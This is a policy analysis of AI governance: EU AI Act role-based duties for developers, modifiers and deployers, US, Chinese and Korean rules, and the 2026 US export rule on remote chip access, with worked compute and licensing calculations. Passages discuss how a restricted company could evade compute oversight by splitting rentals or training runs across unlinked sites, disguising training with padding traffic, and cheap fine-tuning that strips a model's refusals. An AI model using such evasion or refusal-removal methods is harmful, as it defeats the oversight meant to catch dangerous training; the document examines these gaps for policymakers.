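International lawyers and political scientists have a similar dispute about whether one institution or several should govern a global problem. In a 2011 article on climate change, Robert Keohane and David Victor defended a "regime complex", a loosely linked set of institutions with no overall hierarchy. They placed it between a single comprehensive regime and unconnected bodies. Governments' interests vary by issue, so an arrangement that works for one issue may fail for another. With a regime complex, governments can handle issues separately and change one part without renegotiating everything. Keohane and Victor also recognised that one can be incoherent or ineffective.

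In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered whether AI governance should be centralized. They thought that a central international body would have more political weight and would spare governments the cost of following many separate forums, which matters most to poorer countries. It would also reduce forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the answer it wants. But central bodies are slow to create and slow to change, a serious weakness when the technology moves quickly. They also have to choose between strict rules, which deter countries from joining, and weak rules that nearly everyone will accept. Cihon and his co-authors concluded that a well-designed central body could be valuable, but a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation.

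Neither article settles the matter, and the answer may well differ between duties. Forum shopping is especially harmful to a weakest-link duty such as protecting secret weights, because a thief needs only one host in a country with lax rules. That favours a common minimum standard. Research on defences needs a centre less, since several independent laboratories can try different approaches and share whatever works. Incident reports need a common format so that people can compare them, but they do not all have to go to the same office first.

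The same argument arises within the supply chain. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, divides final authority between the developer of a frontier model and the organisation that deploys it. Strong controls on the developer's side would determine whether a dangerous model is released. The deployer would decide whether an AI system may take a particular action, such as changing a live computer system or sending data to another company. Wang compares official guidance from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds more support for distributed responsibility than for control by the developer alone. Of the five, the EU's rules lean most towards the developer.

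Wang prefers the deployer for these decisions partly because it knows the circumstances and bears the consequences. Its knowledge of the circumstances is a convincing reason. But it bears the consequences only to the extent that the law holds it liable, because when a hospital's system fails, the patient is the one injured. Wang, who is affiliated with a company called Ond Holdings, also recommends a specific design for approving and recording AI actions. Two of the six criteria in the comparison, portability between systems and avoiding concentrated power, count against central control by a developer almost by definition.

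### Can one firm make a start?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a way to begin before everyone agrees. They wrote in October 2026, a month after the leaders of the largest frontier developers had said that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

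- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop that has been used or tested. If nobody has used or tested that power, the organisation must say so.

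The proposal is polycentric because each party can put pressure on the others in its own way. Legislatures can attach the questions to defence budgets, investors can ask them before voting their shares, and hospitals can refuse to buy from a supplier that doesn't answer. A developer could publish its answers without waiting for anyone else and without revealing much about what its models can do.

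To show that small beginnings work, Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms, including the football referee, the Roman tribune's veto and automatic trading halts on a falling stock exchange. They report that almost every one began as a rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Their collection doesn't establish this, because it labels each mechanism with the question it illustrates but has no entry for whether one party could start it alone. Some examples seem to show the opposite. Missile inspections between the United States and the Soviet Union required a treaty, and the duty to recall faulty cars came from a 1966 American law that bound all carmakers.

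A further weakness is how Rosenbacke and colleagues selected the mechanisms. They chose them to illustrate principles and ranked them by familiarity. Their list includes some notorious failures, such as Enron's auditor, but omits rules that one party adopted and nobody copied, so it can't show how often starting alone succeeds. Elinor Ostrom, by contrast, compared arrangements that lasted with others that failed. The appendix describes the examples as illustrative and "not evidence" that arrangements from other sectors will transfer to AI. The paper also discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

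The proposal could still be useful if the historical claim is wrong. A developer loses little by publishing who can stop a release, and doing so gives customers and investors something to check. It loses much more by stopping if competitors carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that binding stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of developers have signed up. This would help with developers who are willing to accept losses if enough others do. It would not prevent a developer from withdrawing, or moving its work abroad, when a stop threatened years of investment, and they accept that lasting oversight will need licences, compulsory reporting and legal penalties. Open-weight models are harder still to oversee. Rosenbacke and colleagues would place an independent supervisor inside each frontier developer, but once a model's weights are public there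 is no company in which to place one, and they leave open-weight developers to work out an alternative.

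## What does the law now require of developers, modifiers and deployers?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, amended in July 2026 by the Digital Omnibus on AI, contains the most detailed binding rules. The Act assigns duties by role, and a firm's role depends on what it does. A firm is the provider of a general-purpose model if it develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under the firm's own name. The provider of an AI system does the same with a finished system. In the hospital example, developer A is the model provider, downstream modifier D is the system provider and hospital group E is the deployer. A is American, but the rules apply to it because its model reaches the EU market. The Act has no role for a firm that only owns or runs chips, so compute owner B and compute operator C have no duties under it.

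### Duties that come with the model

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Article 53 requires its provider to write technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

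Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

If A used 3×10^25 operations to train its model, it had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it would pass the threshold, which could be before training finished. A can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. But in its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) rejects the argument that a developer's safeguards have removed the risk. A's duties continue during the dispute.

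Some of these duties are hard for A to carry out alone. Because A rents its machines from C, it must protect premises it does not control, and can do so only through their contract. A must also keep assessing the model's risks for as long as the model is in use. If A has published the weights, this duty extends to copies it cannot see.

Some developers don't have to write documentation or appoint a representative if they publish their model's weights under a genuinely free licence. A still has to do both, because the exemption excludes models with systemic risk. D would be worse off if it had built on a smaller open-weight model, since the developer might not have to tell D anything about how the model works.

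These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

The Act doesn't specify how much D can change A's model before D becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission guidelines, this happens only if D significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They suggest treating D as a provider if its training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A used 3×10^25 operations, so D would become a provider if it used more than 1×10^25.

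If D cannot be expected to know A's figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute 10^25 operations, the legal threshold for a model with systemic risk. D then becomes a model provider at a third of that, or about 3.3×10^24. For an original that took 3×10^26 operations, this fallback threshold is thirty times lower than the ordinary one. If D uses 5×10^24 operations to modify that model, it is a model provider if A has kept the figure secret and D cannot estimate it, but not if A has told D the figure. D should therefore ask A for the figure before it starts training.

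If D crosses the threshold, it must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. Its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the modification.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. It also reasons that A cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will alter the model's risks. It accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says its approach may change. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

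Computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may take a tiny fraction of the original computation. The guidelines call the one-third test indicative, so the Commission might still treat such a modifier as a provider, but its FAQ describes the threshold as the point where a modifier's role changes. Five firms could also modify a model in turn, each adding a fifth of the original computation and together doubling the total, without any of them becoming a provider.

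It may even be unclear whether D has modified the model. If D gives A's model new instructions and a library of treatment guidelines to consult, it has changed only the system around the model, under the distinction Sun and colleagues make. The one-third test then does not apply, no matter how differently the product behaves.

It is also unclear whether A or D made the modification when D orders further training through A's interface and A keeps the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be important in deciding this. If A made the modification, the new version is a later stage of A's own model, and A's risk assessment has to cover it.

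### Duties that come with the system

Most of the rules that would protect E's patients concern the system. They apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, border control and many medical devices. Suppose D's system recommends treatments and is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. D must then manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document it, make it keep logs, give E clear instructions, design it so people can oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. E must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep the logs under its control, and inform D and the authorities of serious incidents.

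None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in service on those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly. If D installs its system in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged, it might never owe these duties for that system. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which duties may be limited because product law already gives at least equal protection.

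A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, a firm becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If E adopted a general office assistant and used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, E would owe all the duties of a system provider.

The original supplier would then stop being the provider of that system. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it would still have to give E sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. But the supplier owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

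Suppliers have a strong incentive to exclude high-risk uses. Mayer Brown describes draft Commission guidance from May 2026 under which a multipurpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses lets the provider avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. Model developers have a similar option. If a developer supplied its model to another company outside the EU and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, the European Commission would treat that company as the model provider once it sold a system containing the model there.

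A separate rule requires D and each supplier whose products go into a high-risk system to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help D needs. The Omnibus added AI models to this rule by name. The rule exempts free open-source components other than general-purpose models. It will be hard to apply to open-weight models, because A may not know that D has downloaded the weights, and the two may have no agreement.

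The three firms also answer to different authorities. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises A as a model provider. The amending law, in the version from the Council of the EU (2026), gives the AI Office exclusive authority over many systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It leaves systems such as medical devices, which have specialised supervisors, to national authorities. National authorities also supervise most deployers.

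For systems under its authority, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, and order that a system be restricted or withdrawn. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait up to four months to hear whether it will. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that dividing powers between the AI Office and national authorities in this way could delay intervention when AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, cause problems.

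### Thresholds and deadlines elsewhere

American states that regulate frontier AI have focused on the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have themselves used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's amended RAISE Act uses similar thresholds and applies from 1 January 2027.

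| Law | Who must report | What brings them under the law | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | Model provider | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, systems | System provider, with notice from the deployer | A high-risk use | Generally 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
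| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 72 hours |

A's model, at 3×10^25 operations, is above the European threshold but well below the American one. A would not have to report to California or New York about this model, whatever its revenue. D and E would not have to report even if A had used ten times as much compute, because neither has done that much training itself. The states also define reportable incidents narrowly, around catastrophic risk and loss of control over a model, so a wrong dose for one patient would not normally qualify.

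China's rules focus on the service. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI bind anyone who provides a generative AI service to the public in China, including through an API. Providers are responsible for the output as if they had produced it themselves, and they must use lawfully sourced data and underlying models. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report to the authorities. The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they probably wouldn't cover a system that only E's doctors used.

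South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European approach. It distinguishes businesses that develop and supply AI from those that use it to offer their own products or services. If the example were set in South Korea, A would be in the first group and D in the second. Businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, a category that includes medical devices, must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, provide for human supervision, and keep records. A hospital that only received D's service would probably count as a user, with far fewer duties. South Korea has separate safety duties for systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, but A's model would again be too small.

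### The duties in the hospital example

The table applies the EU rules as they will stand from August 2028. It assumes that D modified the model with 5×10^24 operations and knew A's original figure, so D is a system provider but not a model provider.

| Duty | Who owes it | What they need from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce the original model's systemic risks | A | D's and E's experience of the model in use |
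| Protect the weights and the machines that hold them | A | C's cooperation and security records |
| Report serious incidents involving the model | A | News of failures from D and E |
| Agree in writing on information, access and help | Two parties: A and D | D's list of needs, A's knowledge of the model |
| Test and document the hospital system | D | A's test results, training information and known failures |
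| Ensure human oversight | Two parties: D designs it, E staffs it | D's instructions, E's knowledge of the wards |
| Report a patient's injury | Two parties: E informs D, D informs the authority | E's records, and often A's help in finding the cause |
| Test D's modified model for systemic risks | Nobody | A's test methods and D's version |
| Find and warn everyone with a copy of published weights | Nobody | A list of holders, which does not exist |

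D reports injuries mainly under the EU's separate rules for medical devices, which set similar deadlines. Under either set of rules, D depends on E to notice that the system was involved.

Under the one-third rule, nobody has to test D's version for systemic risks. A should allow for modifications that it can reasonably foresee, but does not have to examine what D actually did. D must test the hospital system for the risks of its intended use, but does not have to check whether D's training has also made the underlying model more useful for, say, planning a cyberattack. This gap is unimportant if only hospitals can access the model. But if D supplies its version to other firms for uses that are not high-risk, perhaps nobody will ever test it for systemic risks.

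D's own testing relies heavily on what A tells it. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a similar problem. They turned the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into a checklist of questions and applied it to a hypothetical recruitment system built on another company's unmodified model. The system's provider would have to prove compliance but would have difficulty getting the technical information it needed, both before release and during use. The deployer would lack the same information and might struggle to oversee the system properly. The analysis identifies what information a provider would lack in theory, but does not measure how often real developers refuse to share it.

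### What a contract can and cannot change

A and D can divide much of this work by contract. D can pay A to run tests, require A to warn it about new defects within a day, or make A cover the cost of a recall. But D remains the system provider whatever the contract says, because the law assigns that role to whoever supplies the system under its own name. If A promises to file D's incident reports and forgets, D has still broken the law, though it may be able to recover money from A.

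A firm that puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system normally becomes its provider under the Act, but the Act allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently. It does not allow this for a firm that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. A statement excluding high-risk uses can affect who holds which role, but only because the law gives it that effect.

Contracts can also impose similar duties on firms that the Act does not cover. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines how the Act might affect businesses in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. An African supplier outside the Act may still have to accept audits, report incidents and promise compensation to keep a European customer. The supplier owes these duties to the customer, and agreeing to them does not by itself make it subject to the Act. If the supplier breaks its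 promise, the customer can sue or leave but cannot impose a public penalty.

A could also bind compute operator C by writing security duties into their contract. How much A obtains will depend on its bargaining power. A large developer may get a right to inspect C's premises, while a small modifier will probably have to accept standard terms. Okoro and Radeljić note that customers may be unable to get complete information from suppliers because of intellectual property or security concerns, or because their contractual rights are weak. The EU's requirement for a written agreement gives D some leverage, but it doesn't specify how much detail about training data is enough.

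### Should duties lie mainly with the developer?

People who want to put more duties on developers argue that a developer can fix a fault once for everyone. If A's model gives dangerous advice about a drug, A may be able to correct every hosted copy, while a hundred modifiers would each have to discover the fault and work around it. Regulators can also supervise a few developers more easily than thousands of hospitals. Punzi and colleagues' findings support this side too, since a downstream firm can't prove much about a model if the developer withholds the evidence. And in Laufer and colleagues' model, a minimum safety standard that applies only to the downstream firm could lead the developer to invest less.

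Others argue that the developer cannot know what will happen on a particular ward. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran a small shop from an office vending machine. After a poor first attempt, an improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This is an anecdote about two offices, but it illustrates why good results at the developer's site may not carry over to the customer's.

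Cost is another reason to limit each firm's duties. The European Commission defends its high threshold for modifiers by arguing that most firms should be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation. Duties on every small modifier could also discourage adaptations that make a model safer for a particular use. Tsoy's economic model offers some support for rules on downstream firms, however, because firms that face a strict standard may pay the developer for a safer model.

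Part of the dispute disappears when the two sides specify which harm they mean. Developers are better placed to prevent the theft of their models or to test whether a model can help make a weapon, and E can do little about either. Hospitals are better placed to notice that their doctors have stopped checking the system's recommendations. Failures that arise from the model and its use together are harder to assign, such as when a treatment system does well in A's tests and on most patients but badly on a group that neither A nor D tested. Placing the duty on D makes sense if A can tell D enough to find the problem. If trade secrets prevent that, A would have to do more of the testing, with data from E.

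Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that dividing duties better among these roles will be enough for AI agents. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party can pass on what the next one needs to know. An agent that chooses its own tools and steps may behave in ways that no party could have described beforehand. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of fragmented responsibility, and that regulators need better ways to monitor agents in use and intervene when necessary. Neither side has results yet, because the EU's high-risk duties have not begun to apply.

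## What can compute owners and operators be made to do when chips are scattered?

The EU's AI Act places no duties on compute owner B or compute operator C, although developer A could not train a model without them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that companies like C, which they call compute providers, should act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. Under their proposal, C would secure its machines and the model weights on them, and keep records of who uses large amounts of computing so that the authorities have a clearer view of AI development. It would also verify customers' claims, for instance that a training run stays below a legal threshold, and enforce the rules by refusing or suspending service to customers who break them.

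C already does part of the first two jobs because its business requires it to guard its premises and bill customers. Verification is harder because C must find out what customers may prefer to hide. Enforcement depends on a rule made by somebody else. Without one, C would have to decide for itself whether a paying customer's work was too dangerous, and a customer it turned away could go to a competitor.

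### What a bill shows

Suppose C's bill to A shows 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in use for 90 days. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. C can therefore work out the most that A could have done:

10,000 chips × 989 trillion operations × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 operations

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the true figure is lower. At 40% of top speed, the run would take about 3×10^25 operations, which is what A used in the earlier example. But C doesn't know the percentage, and A may have used the chips inefficiently or trained fifty small models instead of one large one, so C can't be sure that A passed the EU's threshold of 10^25. It can't quite rule out California's threshold of 10^26 either, because the H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would double the ceiling.

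Heim and colleagues argue that C can also infer the type of work, mostly from information it already has. In a large training run, thousands of chips typically stay busy for weeks and exchange data constantly. When a finished model answers users, demand rises and falls during the day and the chips work in smaller groups. The distinction is becoming less clear because some training methods have the model produce huge numbers of answers and learn from them, which looks partly like answering users. A customer could also disguise a training run by adding pointless traffic.

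C cannot tell from any of this what a model can do, what data it was trained on, or where its weights went afterwards. Small jobs, such as training that removes a model's refusals, are especially hard to spot among the jobs run by thousands of ordinary accounts.

### Know-your-customer checks

With a know-your-customer check, a practice borrowed from banking, C would at least know whom it is dealing with. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require these checks for customers who use more than a certain amount of computing. The government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed, and providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. They saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, since a provider can cut a customer off at any time, while a seller can't easily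 take back a chip.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed rules along these lines. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the Bureau had finalised the rule. The identity checks were based on an older order, which he left in place.

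### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau next tried to regulate cloud computing through the chips used to provide it. It had restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, but apparently they could still rent time on them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers as data centres there sold computing to customers in China.

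The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts computing for companies (called "restricted companies" below) that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country in the Bureau's group D:5. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes D:5 as the countries under a US arms embargo. There are 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to a TechCrunch account in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

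A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. Only the computing available to restricted companies counts towards this limit. For example, a supplier would need no licence under this part of the rule to send chips to a site with 100,000 H100s if the site rented only 500 of them to Chinese firms.

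The duty continues after delivery. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer of the chips, even if they stay in the same place. The duty therefore applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. American companies that operate data centres abroad are not exempt.

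Suppliers must also ask about their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the Bureau expects them to keep records of a foreign data centre's own customer checks, including checks on who ultimately owns or controls each customer. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the Bureau will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule can cover computing for an unrestricted company that trains models for a restricted one, or supplies models to it.

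The main exemption is for computing used only by commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, and the data centre's supplier must report the arrangement to the Bureau. Licence applications are decided case by case.

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that this provision refers to "significant" computing power without defining it, although the Bureau seems to mean the same limit.

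The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. The Bureau considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach prohibited users. The requirement does not apply if two conditions are both met: the final recipient or user has its headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, and the supplier reports each month who took part in the transaction and how much processing performance it delivered. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which the other law firms' summaries do not specifically mention. This may make little practical difference because the United States already required licences for most of the Middle East, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

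### How to count to 12 million

The unit, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. With 16-bit numbers, an H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips, so the limit of 12 million equals about 758 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA reports, citing TechCrunch.

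Separate sites count together if they are "linked data centres", which Holland & Knight describes as sites networked to operate as one pooled resource. Suppose a Chinese company wants to rent 900 H100s outside China.

| Arrangement | TPP that counts | Licence needed for the data centres? |
|---|---|---|
| 900 chips at one site | 14.2 million | Yes |
| 300 chips at each of three linked sites | 14.2 million in total | Yes |
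| 300 chips at each of three unlinked sites | 4.7 million at each | No |

A supplier might still need a licence in the third case if the chips were going to one of the five countries.

The limit of 758 H100s is comparatively low. The Bureau's 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, which it never enforced and has now withdrawn, would have allowed shipments of 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. The limit is also less than 0.05% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using in December 2025.

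At 40% of top speed, 758 H100s would need more than three years to train a model the size of A's. They could do the work of downstream modifier D, who used 5×10^24 operations, in a little over six months, and could finish a modification that needs less compute much sooner. The limit therefore seriously hinders training a new frontier model at one site, but hinders altering an open-weight model much less.

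Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia has used a different measure, telling data centre operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. A site with 10,000 H100s could meet this requirement and still rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the Bureau's limit.

### The rule applied to B and C

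Suppose A is American, B is an American leasing company and C is a Malaysian one. C can keep renting its existing chips to A without a licence. But a supplier that sends C more chips will probably need one, because the chips are going to a Malaysian company in one of the five countries. B's American headquarters probably wouldn't exempt the shipment, since B neither receives nor uses the chips. A does use them, but from another continent, so it is less clear whether A counts as the end user.

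C then agrees to rent 900 H100s to a firm in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. C must get a licence first, even if B's supplier handled all the original imports. B may be responsible too, because National Law Review lists the owner among the parties that may need authorisation when the use of the chips changes. But B mainly sees lease payments, which stay the same whoever the customer is. To protect itself, B would need a lease that requires C to disclose the ultimate parent of each large customer and lets B end the lease if C refuses.

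C would also have to ask A about its customers, because if A trains a model for a Chinese company on C's machines, or supplies one to it, C's service to A may count towards the limit. A may be reluctant to give its customer list to a supplier, particularly one that also serves its competitors. It isn't clear how the limit applies if A publishes its weights and a Chinese company downloads them.

Repossession may also need permission. If C stops paying and B hands the chips to another Malaysian operator, that is probably a transfer within Malaysia, which requires a licence even if no restricted company is involved. A lender that plans to place the chips quickly with a new operator would have to allow for the licensing delay. The licensing process would also let the Bureau check who will run the chips next.

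### When nobody sees the whole

B and C at least have a contract with each other. In larger data centres, according to Mondaq's summary of the 2025 rule, different parties may own the building, guard it, own the servers, control access to the software and use the computing. Each could claim that another was responsible for checking customers. The new rule appears to make them all liable, which removes that excuse but may lead to five sets of overlapping checks. A regulator could instead make the operator primarily responsible and require the owner to confirm that there is an operator able to meet that responsibility.

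Customers can also divide their work among several clouds. A restricted company could rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators, for a total of 2,800, while every operator stayed below the limit. None of the four could tell that the company was also renting from the others. If they all reported large customers and their ultimate parents to one public body, that body could add up the rentals. The Bureau's new monthly reports already identify ultimate parents, but they cover certain chip shipments, not rentals.

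A single training run can be divided the same way. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections between them. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023), several groups of chips each trained their own copy of a model for hundreds of steps before combining the changes. With eight groups, the model performed as well as one trained the ordinary way, while the groups communicated 500 times less.

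The savings can be large enough to make a special network unnecessary. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes. If each step lasts ten seconds, sending that much data after every step requires a connection of 16 gigabits a second, while sending it every 500 steps requires an average of 32 megabits a second, which many homes have. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model of this size, INTELLECT-1, on chips spread over three continents.

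That model was tiny by frontier standards, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model this way without being noticed. But a run as large as A's would take only about 2,400 H100s working for a year at 40% of top speed. These would fit into four sites just below the limit, assuming that spreading them out didn't reduce efficiency. The four sites might legally count as linked, since they would be working on one model. But each operator would see only a customer that occasionally sent large files elsewhere. Operators could ask customers to declare whether a job is part of a larger one, and the combined reports might reveal the same parent company running similar jobs at the same times. Hiding a much larger run would be far harder. A company would need more than 2,000 such sites to match OpenAI's estimated computing power in December 2025.

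Know-your-customer checks don't help when a company trains models on its own chips, as Google does, because there is no customer to check. The company would have to report on itself, and the authorities would need other evidence to compare with its reports, most obviously chip sales and electricity use. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These figures could reveal a large undeclared cluster, but not what it was being used for.

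Chips outside American control are a more basic limit. The Bureau claims authority over many foreign-made chips because American technology went into making them, and they remain under its rules after a foreign firm builds them into a server. In 2025, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" its regulations. But it has few practical ways to inspect a Chinese data centre full of Chinese chips. Ordinary customer checks also cannot catch smuggled chips, and Tom's Hardware mentions that Nvidia's advanced B300 chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom. Stricter rules on American chips may also push buyers towards other suppliers, and operators using those suppliers' chips would have no reason to report to Washington.

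Privacy is a reasonable objection to closer monitoring, because C's machines hold A's trade secrets and, if C also serves hospitals, patients' records. Most of the checks described here don't require C to read any of that data. A public body would need to know who the customer is, who owns it, how many chips it used and for how long. C could leave out small customers and ask for more detail only when a customer's explanation doesn't fit its usage. This would protect most customers fairly well, but a competitor can learn how A's research is going even from a record of chip hours, so the public body would have to keep that record confidential.

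### May the Bureau regulate a service?

The Bureau's legal authority over computing services is uncertain. It had previously advised companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access through the cloud. Congress has not passed the bill, and an operator could reasonably argue that the Bureau would not have needed it if it already had the power.

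The Bureau answers that it is regulating how an exported chip is used, which is a more familiar kind of export control. It also maintains that part of the restriction is old. A 2023 rule already required a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company based in China, and in May the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this includes such a company's subsidiaries outside China. The Bureau now adds that "for" has always covered a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half the computing, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* criticises this as retroactive, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing sold as a service.

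The Bureau's case seems stronger for new shipments than for operators that already have their chips. A supplier exporting a chip today must warn the recipient that certain later uses need permission, so the recipient accepts the chip on those terms. But C may have bought its chips when the Bureau's guidance suggested that it could rent them to anyone. WilmerHale also observes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licences for existing data centres would lift.

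Even if a court sided with C on the service itself, the Bureau would still have a good deal of leverage. It can refuse licences for future chips, and The Vanguard USA reports that operators who don't obtain a licence within the 90 days risk future export restrictions. An operator that needs new chips every few years may comply with a rule even if it thinks it could defeat it in court. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) predicts that compliance will be difficult, because operators share machines among customers and move work between connected sites.

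### Export control and AI safety

The rule is meant to keep foreign rivals from using American chips. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Some of the uses it has in mind are dangerous, such as weapons development, but whether a company needs a licence depends mainly on where its customer is headquartered and hardly at all on what the customer's model can do.

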